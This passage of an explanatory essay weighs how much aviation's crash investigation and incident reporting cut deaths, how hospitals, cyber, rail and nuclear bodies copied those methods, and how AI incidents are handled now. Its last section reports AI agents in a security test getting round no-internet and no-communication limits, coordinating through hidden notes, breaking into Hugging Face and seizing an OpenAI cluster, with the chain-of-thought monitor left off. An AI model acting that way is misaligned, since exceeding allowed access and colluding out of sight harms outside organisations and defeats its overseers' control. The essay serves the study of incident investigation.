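Congress has tried to impose some of the changes by law. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. The NTSB had objected to the original House bill because it did not fully require ADS-B In (Ryan, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, 2026). Negotiators then spent months on the differences between the two bills, especially over military aircraft.

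Lawmakers announced a final agreement on 7 December 2026, which Walsh describes in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026). Aircraft that must broadcast their position would also have to carry ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's broadcasts, by the end of 2031. The FAA would review helicopter routes across the country, and the military could no longer use an exemption for sensitive missions to fly routine flights without broadcasting. The Black Hawk was not broadcasting, but the NTSB concluded that this did not contribute to the collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet had no receiver. Both chambers still have to vote on the agreement, which they expect to include in a larger year-end package. If it becomes law, the deadline for airlines to install the receivers will fall almost seven years after the collision.

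## How much of the fall in deaths came from learning?

Despite the system's failure over the Potomac, flying became far safer overall during the decades in which safety boards and reporting schemes operated. Aircraft, engines, training and air traffic control also changed, so the 39-fold fall in deaths per boarding does not prove that learning caused much of it. Learning here means changing an aircraft, rule or procedure because of what an accident or near miss revealed. Researchers cannot compare two identical airline industries, only one of which investigated its crashes, so they rely on weaker comparisons between aircraft, airlines and kinds of flying.

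### Newer aircraft

Besides learning, the most obvious explanation for the fall in deaths is better aircraft. Turbine engines fail less often than the piston engines they replaced, and the first jets were much more dangerous than today's. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average fatal accident rate for each.

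| Generation | Examples | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Comet, Boeing 707 | Early jets with dials and gauges | 2.45 |
| 2, from 1964 | Boeing 727, DC-10 | Better autopilots | 1.11 |
| 3, from 1980 | Boeing 757, most later 737s | Cockpit screens, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4, from 1988 | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 | Fly-by-wire: computers that carry the pilot's commands and can prevent a stall | 0.04 |

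The rate in the last row is about a sixtieth of the rate in the first, but the figures come from different years. The first generation's rate is from about 1981, the second's is from about 2008, and the other two are from 2025. A jet flying in 2025 also benefits from better-trained crews, better airports and better traffic control. Only the third and fourth generations can be compared in the same year, and their rates differ by a factor of about three.

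Even that gap is uncertain. The fourth generation's rate is based on fewer than ten fatal accidents in a decade, and Airbus left out the Air India crash, which involved a fourth-generation Boeing 787, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its own aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) allows a closer comparison. For each type of aircraft, it gives the lifetime rate of crashes that killed someone on board and destroyed the aircraft. The original 737 of the 1960s had 0.87 such crashes per million departures, the 1980s version 0.27 and the late-1990s version 0.08. The Airbus A320 family, not counting the newest model, had 0.07. Airbus puts the late-1990s 737 in the third generation and the A320 in the fourth, yet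 their rates are almost identical. The gap between the generations is therefore probably due in good part to the age of the aircraft and who flies them, and less to fly-by-wire.

New technology can also make an aircraft more dangerous. The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has a rate of 0.27, more than three times that of the model it replaced. In 2018 and 2019, two of them crashed after software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. Regulators grounded the aircraft and Boeing redesigned the software. The MAX had no further crash of this kind through 2025. If airlines had bought newer aircraft but nobody had investigated the crashes, more people would have died in the MAX.

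The timing of the improvement is evidence against giving confidential reporting most of the credit. Boeing notes that fatal accident rates improved dramatically in the first decade of jet travel, well before ASRS opened in 1976. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces accident rates for individual US airlines. American's fell from 24.8 per million departures in 1957–1960 to 7.7 in 1966–1970, while United's stayed at about 12. But governments had been investigating crashes since the 1920s, so this early progress doesn't show whether investigation worked.

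### Technology that came from accidents

Some of the rival explanations overlap with learning. Airbus calculates that the rate of fatal flights into terrain was 87 per cent lower for third-generation jets than for second-generation jets, and credits cockpit screens, navigation computers and terrain warnings. Regulators and airlines adopted the terrain warnings in response to crashes such as TWA 514 and Cali, so some of that fall came from learning as well as from technology.

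Fly-by-wire is harder to classify. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, fourth-generation jets, which use it, have had 91 per cent fewer fatal losses of control per flight than the third generation, and none in the last decade. Designers knew from many earlier crashes that pilots could stall a working aircraft, but they also needed computers that did not exist in 1970. Accidents contributed less to the adoption of turbine engines, because airlines bought jets largely for their speed and running costs.

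*Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013), a review of the economic research, adds simulators, navigation aids, traffic management and weather forecasting to the list. It names the careful investigation of past accidents as another major contributor, but does not try to estimate how much each one mattered. These causes also overlap. Crews can safely practise for an engine failure or a sudden downdraught in a simulator, and instructors often know which emergencies to include because of earlier crashes. The Grand Canyon collision of 1956 helped persuade Congress to create the FAA and pay for more radar. Many safety rules also began as responses to crashes, though regulators wrote others for hazards that engineers had predicted.

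There is only weak evidence for another explanation, that airlines became safer because they feared lawsuits or losing customers. According to Oster and colleagues, the economist Ian Savage found that airlines do not seem to compete on safety, because passengers cannot easily tell which airline is safer and won't pay extra for a difference they don't notice. Studies of whether profitable airlines are safer have had conflicting results. One from 1986 found no significant link, and one from 1990 found a link only among small and medium-sized airlines.

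Liability may even have made private flying more dangerous. Stricter product liability raised manufacturers' insurance costs, which pushed up the price of new light aircraft, so owners bought fewer and kept flying old ones. A 2008 study estimated that the accident rate would otherwise have been substantially lower. A single airline crash, however, can cost an airline or manufacturer hundreds of millions of dollars. Fear of that loss must have some effect, but an airline still has to find out what might cause a crash.

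### Do airlines improve after accidents?

Haunschild and Sullivan tested whether airlines learn from their own experience. They studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. For each airline and year, they calculated the number of accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures and checked whether it depended on those the airline had in the previous three years, giving the most recent ones the most weight. They adjusted for factors including the airline's size, age and profits.

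Airlines with more past events had lower rates afterwards, but the effect was small. Each recent event was associated with a fall of about 1 per cent of the average rate, and in some versions of the analysis the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Some of the fall may be regression to the mean rather than learning. If an airline that normally has four incidents a year has eight through bad luck, it will probably have about four the next year even if nobody changes anything. Haunschild and Sullivan thought this an unlikely explanation for one of their narrower results, because regression to the mean should also have appeared in other kinds of accident and did not. Their argument doesn't rule it out for the overall effect.

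The study's main finding was that the variety of causes matters more than the number of events. It sorted causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and scored each airline's recent events by how evenly the causes were spread. An accident with two mechanical failures and one pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical failure, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. Airlines with one standard deviation more variety within each event later had 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average rate of about four.

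An airline executive gave them an example of why this might happen. The airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without having the ice removed from the aircraft. In the other, mechanics forgot to put covers back on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Because the accidents looked so different, the airline searched for something they had in common and found that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying to keep flights on time. If both accidents had been similar pilot errors, managers might have just blamed the pilots.

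The twelve largest airlines did not benefit from variety. Their rates fell as the whole industry accumulated more miles, which could mean that they learned from other airlines' accidents. But total miles flown rise every year, as do the numbers of new aircraft and safety rules. Haunschild and Sullivan say that this measure probably includes technology and regulation as well as learning. Their study therefore cannot separate the effects of learning, technology and regulation for the airlines that carry most passengers.

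*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) covers US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Its statistical model, which is suited to counts of rare events, compares each airline with itself in other years, so permanent differences between airlines could not distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning.

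According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category of event that people knew had caused accidents before. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* lists some near misses that did not prompt improvement, including faulty cockpit displays, false alarms, congested taxiways and poor braking after landing.

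Madsen and colleagues illustrate the danger with Southwest flight 1455. In March 2000 its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The Boeing 737 ran off the end, went through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Approaches like this had worked before, and each success made them seem more normal. On a longer runway, the same landing would probably have ended safely, and nobody would have learned from it.

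Near misses are often hard to interpret. In one month, monitoring equipment at Atlanta's airport recorded 21 occasions on which aircraft on the ground were within three seconds of a possible collision, but none collided. A manager could conclude either that Atlanta's crews and controllers were skilled at working close together or that they had been lucky.

Both studies support the idea that airlines learn, but neither can measure how much of the fall in deaths this explains. Most of the events in Haunschild and Sullivan's data killed nobody, and comparisons between airlines miss lessons that reach every airline at once. If an ASRS report leads the FAA to correct a chart, they all become safer on the same day, including those that have never had a near miss there. The studies could overestimate learning because of regression to the mean and still miss some of its largest benefits.

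### Private flying

Private pilots in the United States have the same safety board as the airlines and can report to the same ASRS. If investigation and reporting were enough, private flying should have become safer about as fast as airline flying. The figures below combine the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. General Aviation Safety Data* with the 2024 rate in the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*.

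| Year | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours of private flying | Yearly fall since the previous row (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.27 | |
| 1975 | 2.20 | 2.6% |
| 1999 | 1.26 | 2.3% |
| 2024 | 0.72 | 2.2% |

The risk of death in airline travel fell by more than 7 per cent a year. The airline and private-flying measures differ, but not by enough to explain the gap between their rates of decline. Insurance Journal (2017) also describes private-flying deaths as falling far more slowly than airline deaths. In 2024 private flying had 300 deaths on board, while the major US airlines had none. The pace of decline in private flying also hardly changed after ASRS opened in 1976. These figures show no sign that reporting had a large effect on private flying.

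Private flying differs from airline flying in almost every other way. Many private pilots fly alone, in older aircraft, with less training and no company to check on them. The rules are looser, partly because private pilots mostly risk their own lives. An airline that receives a finding can change its manuals, train thousands of pilots in simulators and check from flight data whether they follow the new procedure. A private owner can read the same accident report and do nothing, or never read it.

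These differences make it impossible to say how much of the gap comes from equipment and how much from the ability to act on findings. The comparison does show that an independent investigator and a confidential reporting scheme are not enough to produce an airline's safety record, which rules out the simplest argument for copying aviation.

### Why the regional comparison proves little

Outside Africa, IATA's figures do not show lower accident rates in regions that complete more accident reports. If anything, those regions have slightly higher rates. The former Soviet states complete 81 per cent of reports as required, the highest share of any region, and their airlines have 2.26 accidents per million flights. North Asia completes 67 per cent and has a rate of 0.18, the lowest in the world. Africa does seem to support the case for investigation. Countries there complete only 19 per cent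 of reports, and African airlines have the world's highest accident rate, 9.37 per million flights.

It would be a mistake to conclude from this that reports are useless, because the comparison has several faults:

- IATA assigns a report to the country where the accident happened, but an accident to the region where the airline is registered. If an African airliner crashes in France, the two figures count it in different places.
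- The completion rates cover 2019–2023 and the accident rates 2021–2025.
- The numbers are tiny. Airlines from the former Soviet states had about three accidents a year and North Asian airlines about one.
- The mix of aircraft differs. In the former Soviet states, propeller-driven airliners had 24.05 accidents per million flights and jets 0.77.

Wealth also affects both figures. A country that cannot afford trained investigators probably also struggles to pay for radar, well-lit runways and inspectors, and its airlines may fly older aircraft. Africa could therefore have few reports and many accidents even if neither caused the other. Countries also benefit from each other's investigations. When American investigators find a fault in a Boeing, the manufacturer fixes it on Chinese airlines' planes too, whatever share of its own reports China completes.

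### The Safety Team's 83 per cent

The best-known claim for deliberate learning is that the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint industry and government group, cut the risk of death on US airlines by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Even the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), which praises the team, attributes the fall to its work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

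US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents and 841 deaths in the 30 months before the team's founding, according to AeroSafety World (2007), so risk would probably have fallen somewhat without the team. If US risk, set at 100 in 1998, had followed the worldwide trend in Barnett's figures, it would have fallen to 46 by 2008. It fell to 17. The difference between 46 and 17 includes the effects of the team's work, the recovery from a run of bad luck, and any new aircraft or rules that reached the United States sooner than other countries. But China and other countries adopted some of the team's measures, so the worldwide trend may also include a little of the team's effect.

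The size of the fall also depends on the measure. Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, observed that there was no consensus on how best to measure the risk of flying. For most of the decade, the US government tracked the rate of fatal accidents, regardless of how many people each one killed. *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met* gives this rate as 0.037 per 100,000 departures in 2001 and 0.022 in 2007, more than twice the target of 0.010. If that target represented the promised 80 per cent cut, the original rate was about 0.05 and the actual fall was about 56 per cent, almost exactly the world trend. In 2008 the government replaced this measure with one based on deaths, according to White House figures.

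The 83 per cent figure, like IATA's fatality risk, weights each crash by the share of people on board who died, so a crash with no survivors counts as one planeload. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) adds up to only 13.9 planeloads in 23 years, or about six per decade, so a single crash with no survivors changes a decade's total by about a sixth.

The team also made its own estimate, a 73 per cent reduction by 2007. It reviewed past accidents and judged how much each of its projects would have reduced the risk of each one. This method is sensible for choosing projects but poor for evaluating them, because the estimate depends on the judgement of people who believed in the projects and would have been the same whatever happened on real flights.

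Most of the 83 per cent decline would probably have happened without the team. But the team probably sped it up, because it started with terrain warnings, which addressed one of the biggest causes of death.

### How much credit learning deserves

Nobody can give learning a fixed percentage of the 39-fold fall, partly because the causes' effects multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that better aircraft alone cut the risk to a tenth and learning alone cut it to a quarter. Together they would cut it 40-fold, from 100 deaths to 2.5. Learning would prevent 75 deaths if it came first, but only 7.5 if better aircraft had already prevented 90. Its share of the fall would be 77 per cent in the first case and 8 per cent in the second, even though four times as many people would die without it in both.

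A better question is therefore how many times higher the death rate would be if nobody had learned from accidents. Nobody knows the number, but it must be well above one. Flights into terrain, the 737's rudder and the MAX's software all killed people until investigators worked out what was wrong, and newer aircraft alone would not have fixed these problems.

The case that crash investigation reduced deaths is stronger than the case that confidential reporting did. ASRS has led to undisputed corrections, such as the Gipper charts, but no study has shown that it lowered the death rate. Airlines have also learned least from the near misses that looked harmless. Both methods depend on someone with the power and money to act on the findings. Airlines and their regulators usually have that power and money, but private pilots often don't.

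## What happened when other fields copied aviation?

Hospitals, cybersecurity officials, railways and nuclear plants have all borrowed methods from aviation, and their experience is a rough test of whether those methods work elsewhere. Hospitals collected millions of reports with little sign that patients became safer, and a US board that reviewed cyberattacks lasted three years. Railways and nuclear operators got better results from schemes that required people who could change the work to deal with each finding.

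### Millions of reports from hospitals

In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It cited aviation as an example and proposed two kinds of reporting. Hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries, and staff could confidentially report errors that did little or no harm. According to AHRQ, NASA and NTSB officials described aviation's system to US health policymakers and presented mandatory investigation and voluntary reporting as both necessary.

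The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the largest hospital system in the United States, copied aviation most directly. In 2000 it agreed with NASA to set up a version of ASRS for its hospitals. Staff sent reports to NASA, which removed the names and looked for hazards. Under the department's separate internal scheme, a hospital team investigated serious events and near misses, and the hospital's director had to accept or reject each proposed remedy. This scheme could change a ward's procedures directly, which NASA could not do because it could only pass on warnings. No published study appears to show that the NASA scheme reduced harm to patients.

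England built a much larger national reporting system. NHS England's *Quarter 2 2025/26 (July, August, September 2025)* counts 834,454 events in three months. Of these, 97 per cent were incidents, and most of the rest were risks, outcomes and examples of good care. At that rate, health staff in England record as many events in twelve days as ASRS received in all of 2023. Most of this reporting is voluntary, so staff are willing to report.

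In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) argues that medicine copied the wrong part of aviation. Early advocates liked to imagine a mechanic finding a faulty orange wire in one aircraft, and airlines everywhere then checking the same wire. They paid less attention to the people who investigate the wire, work out which other aircraft have it and get it replaced. Aviation had spent decades investigating crashes before it began collecting reports of less serious events. Medicine had no such history, and built databases, forms and classification schemes instead.

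Macrae contrasts the two approaches:

| | Airlines and similar industries | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| What should staff report? | Serious, specific or surprising events | Anything that may concern safety |
| How many reports are wanted? | Few enough to review each one thoroughly | As many as possible |
| Who receives them? | An independent safety team | Often the reporter's own manager |
| What are they for? | Deciding what to investigate | Counting events and charting trends |

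The contrast is somewhat overstated, since ASRS also accepts reports of minor slips and analyses only some reports in full. But the volume of healthcare reports does cause problems. Patient falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in England's national system at the time, or some 340,000 reports. Macrae thinks hospitals could count common falls better in other ways, and that repeated reports of the same kind of event suggest a culture that is good at reporting incidents but poor at learning from them.

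If a nurse gives one patient a drug meant for another, Macrae would treat the mistake alone as reason enough to investigate. He would not ask the nurse to fill in a longer form, because early details are often wrong. An investigator could then find out whether the two patients had similar names, whether the ward was short-staffed that night, and whether other hospitals label the drug in the same confusing way. *Incident reporting and patient safety*, a BMJ editorial, also argues that analysing a few incidents thoroughly is probably worth more than looking quickly at many.

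English hospitals investigate only a tiny share of the events their staff report. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), led by Penny Dash, estimates that they carry out up to 3,000 safety investigations and about 15,000 smaller reviews a year. At the 2025 rate of reporting, that is about one investigation for every 1,100 recorded events. Britain's rail accident investigators received 488 notifications in 2025, took a first look at 54 and fully investigated 16, or about one in 30 notifications (RAIB, 2026). The ratios are not directly comparable, because railways mainly report fairly serious events, but the rail investigators can at least consider every case.

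### Did patients become safer?

Fifteen years after *To Err Is Human*, there was still little evidence that reporting had made healthcare safer, partly because the number of reports, as with ASRS, can't show whether safety has changed. Dash used other evidence and concluded that a decade of heavy spending on safety in England had brought "relatively small improvements". The new safety bodies alone cost at least £60 million a year. Dash estimated that about 780 fewer people would have died of unsafe care in 2022 if the UK had matched the best tenth of rich countries.

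The evidence is better for training copied from airline crews. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied 108 veterans' hospitals, 74 of which had taught surgical teams to brief one another before operations and to speak up about problems. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent in those hospitals and by 7 per cent in the 34 still waiting for the training. The hospitals were not assigned at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

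Surgical checklists, another idea from aviation, have a more mixed record. In a 2009 trial in eight hospitals around the world, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent once teams began using a checklist. When Ontario introduced checklists across the province, the rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could have been due to chance. One likely reason is that staff can tick every box without having the conversation the checklist is supposed to prompt.

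### England's independent health investigator

In 2017 England began to add the missing investigations by creating a national investigator of patient safety, which became the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) in 2023. HSSIB can enter premises and demand documents, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet. It does not assign blame. Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026) notes that the government modelled HSSIB on Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), and that HSSIB keeps evidence confidential and cannot penalise hospitals.

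This confidentiality, which officials call a "safe space", seems to work. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, said healthcare staff often give its investigators information they would keep from a regulator. The protection has exceptions for criminal liability and serious breaches of regulations, but Benneyworth said HSSIB sets a very high bar for using them.

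HSSIB has only about 50 staff for a health service with some 600 million patient contacts a year. In the year to March 2026 it published 16 investigation reports containing 20 recommendations (HSSIB, 2026). It sends its recommendations only to national bodies, which have to get thousands of hospitals and clinics to change. Jeremy Hunt, who founded HSSIB's predecessor when he was health secretary, told the committee that often very little happens after a recommendation, while airlines act on one instantly.

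Hunt exaggerated how fast aviation moves, since many NTSB recommendations take years. But British air investigators get a strong response. According to the AAIB's *Annual Safety Review 2025*, they made nine recommendations that year, and their investigations directly led the industry to take another 97 significant safety actions on its own initiative.

HSSIB's best claim to have reduced harm concerns aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery that doctors can mistake for less serious conditions. HSSIB says better diagnosis has helped more than 300 additional patients a year reach life-saving treatment. Benneyworth told MPs that the recommendation was saving 300 lives a year, which is a stronger claim, since some treated patients still die and some might have survived anyway. Both figures come from HSSIB, and other efforts to improve diagnosis may deserve part of the credit. Even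 so, a few investigations that helped 300 people a year would be worth far more than most of the reports in the national database.

Dash objected instead that hospital staff could not tell which recommendations to follow first. Thirty public inquiries over thirty years had produced more than 1,400 recommendations, and most health recommendations came without an estimate of their cost. Dash also told the committee that HSSIB had moved from specific failures to broad problems that managers already knew about, such as patients being treated in corridors. That criticism is reasonable, because an investigator is most useful when nobody yet knows the cause. Hunt wanted a national board to decide within six months whether to accept each recommendation, and to name who would carry it out and by when.

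To reduce the overcrowding, Dash proposed moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates hospitals. The government included the move in its 2026 Health Bill and promised an internal wall to keep the evidence confidential. Hunt feared that a midwife who described a breach of the rules would not trust such a wall if the regulator on the other side could close the maternity unit. Macrae pointed out that HSSIB also investigates the CQC. The CQC warned of a conflict of interest that it did not yet know how to resolve, according to Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*.

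Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that the government dropped the plan in October 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care confirmed that the bill would preserve HSSIB's current status. England kept the separation that Congress gave the NTSB in 1974, after ministers had spent more than a year planning to end it.

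### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Russian hackers broke into US government networks in 2020 through an update from the software company SolarWinds. President Biden responded by ordering the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which began work in 2022. The administration modelled it on the NTSB (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*), but Lawfare calls the comparison "loose".

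| | NTSB | CSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order |
| Who decides on the cause? | Full-time board members | Government officials and volunteers from industry |
| Can it compel evidence? | Yes | No |
| Which cases does it take? | Every civil aviation accident | Those it or the government chooses |
| Does the law require anyone to answer its recommendations? | Yes, the Department of Transportation | No |

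The CSRB's industry members knew the technology, as Boeing's engineers do in an NTSB investigation. But Boeing's engineers only help the NTSB establish the facts and have no vote on the cause, while the CSRB's industry members helped write its conclusions. When the board reviewed a breach at Microsoft, another member served as deputy chair because the usual one, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, a Microsoft competitor.

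In that 2023 breach, hackers linked to China obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to confirm customers' identities. They used it to forge logins and read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board's 2024 report concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft could not say how the hackers got the key. It had published a likely explanation and corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked about it.

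Microsoft had announced a security programme months before the report came out, and afterwards expanded it and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The board could therefore get answers, and probably some change, without a subpoena, at least from a company that sells to the government and chose to cooperate.

Biden had ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds hack, but it instead examined a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) criticises the lack of public criteria for choosing cases. It argues that the board needed the power to subpoena companies that would not cooperate, and a law requiring government agencies to respond to its recommendations.

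On 20 January 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the CSRB, according to SecureWorld (2025). The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into major telecom companies. It had published only three reviews, on the Log4j flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the Microsoft breach, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*.

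The order that dismissed the board's members covered every committee, so it is not evidence that anyone was punishing the board for its Microsoft report, which Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked* (2025) calls "scathing". The board was vulnerable because its legal basis let a new administration dismiss all its members in a day, whereas abolishing the NTSB would take an act of Congress. Senators have since asked the department to bring the board back, and a 2026 bill would create a board for both cyber and AI incidents.

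### Railways and nuclear plants

The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, started a confidential scheme for reporting close calls in 2007. If a crew in a rail yard drives through a switch set the wrong way without derailing, it can report it to NASA, which removes the names, as it does for pilots. NASA then passes the report to a team of managers, union members and regulators who know that railway. They look for the cause and propose a remedy to the company, such as a clearer sign or a different way of confirming the switch's position by radio. The company and the regulator promise not to punish the crew for what it reported.

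This combines NASA's independence with the local knowledge of an airline's ASAP committee. An evaluation for the regulator found that safety improved at pilot sites, including through fewer derailments, and that relations between workers and managers improved too. The sites were few and had volunteered, so the results may not apply to less willing companies.

The largest freight railways stayed out of the reporting program for years. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, all of them promised to join. A year later only Norfolk Southern had joined, enrolling about 1,000 employees. The others wanted more freedom to discipline workers who reported. A similar dispute led airline pilots to leave ASAP.

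The nuclear industry had a case like TWA 514. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water. They recovered in time, but no clear warning reached the operators of similar reactors. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

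Later that year, US plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It studies events at every plant and sends recommendations to all of them. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants spends weeks at each site, observes the work and checks whether the owner has acted on earlier recommendations. INPO grades each plant and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives when they meet. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

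Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called the nuclear plant owners "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book of that name. After Three Mile Island, every owner understood that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, which gave them a reason to share embarrassing details and press the weakest plants to improve. They also knew that the government's nuclear regulator could shut down a plant whose owner ignored the others.

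The average US reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The drop cannot all be credited to INPO, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Peer review also missed at least one serious hazard. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO does not publish its plant reports or grades, so outsiders cannot easily tell what else it has missed.

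Unlike England's reporting system and the CSRB, the railway teams and INPO had a regular way to turn a finding into a change at a particular workplace. The railway team includes managers who can change procedures, and INPO's inspectors come back to check. Both schemes also cover a fairly small number of organisations that do similar work with similar equipment. A remedy for one reactor will often suit another, but a remedy for an operating theatre may be no use to a mental health ward.

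### Nine industries compared

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries. It describes each system by seven features, including who receives the reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous and what happens after a report arrives. Listing that last feature separately fits what happened in medicine, where hospitals copied aviation's forms and databases but did much less to plan what they would do with the reports.

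Regulators run some of the nine systems, and agencies with no power to regulate run others. So not every scheme needs to keep reports away from the regulator the way ASRS does. That separation matters most when a report would expose its writer to punishment. A nurse who reports giving the wrong drug, for example, has more to fear from the regulator than a company that reports a broken pump.

Wei and Heim compare how the systems are designed, not how many deaths or injuries each has prevented, so their study can't establish which design works best. The evidence that following up on reports matters more than collecting many of them still comes mainly from individual cases. England may eventually provide a better test, because it ran a reporting system for more than a decade before it added an independent investigator. For now, HSSIB's 50 staff are probably too few to visibly change national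 figures for patient harm.

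## How are AI failures reported and investigated now?

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB or ASRS. In 2026, AI agents (models that can use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) broke into several outside organisations' computers. The companies running the agents mostly decided what to investigate, who could see the evidence and when to tell the people affected. California and the European Union already require developers to report some AI incidents, but California officials judged that the year's best-known case fell below the state's threshold.

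### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have no solution. The agents had no direct internet access and no permission to communicate with one another. They got around both limits and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

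Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 16 and 17 July dates come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a software store that they all use |
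| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and an OpenAI team notices some of the messages and the forbidden access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the store. OpenAI's security team opens an incident, closes the flaws it has found and later rebuilds the store |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face passwords exposed online and break into its servers |
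| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alarm at OpenAI flags unusual use of credentials. Agents have by now taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

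More than seven weeks passed between the team's observation in late May and the alarm on 19 July. The people who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They wiped it only as a side effect of rebuilding the store, then let the tests resume. United likewise had a warning before the crash of TWA 514, but it did not reach the crew who needed it.

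OpenAI also had a system that monitors a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though this may be optimistic if they include lessons from this case. It also ran the tests without the safeguards it applies to its products. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold.

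### Who investigated, and what they could see

OpenAI led the investigation and had the security company CrowdStrike check its understanding of events. OpenAI (2026) says it also shut down and encrypted the unreleased model that had led the attack. Hugging Face investigated separately. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that it used AI tools to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, hired outside forensic experts and notified the police.

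OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risk, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and why. The three investigators took no payment. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days on its premises, but invited them back twice after they found gaps in the data, for a total of six days. It gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw reasoning.

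In a crash investigation, the safety board decides what to examine. Here OpenAI set the scope, which mostly covered the week from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. They therefore could not examine why the warning in May had no effect, which a safety board would probably have considered one of the most important questions in the case.

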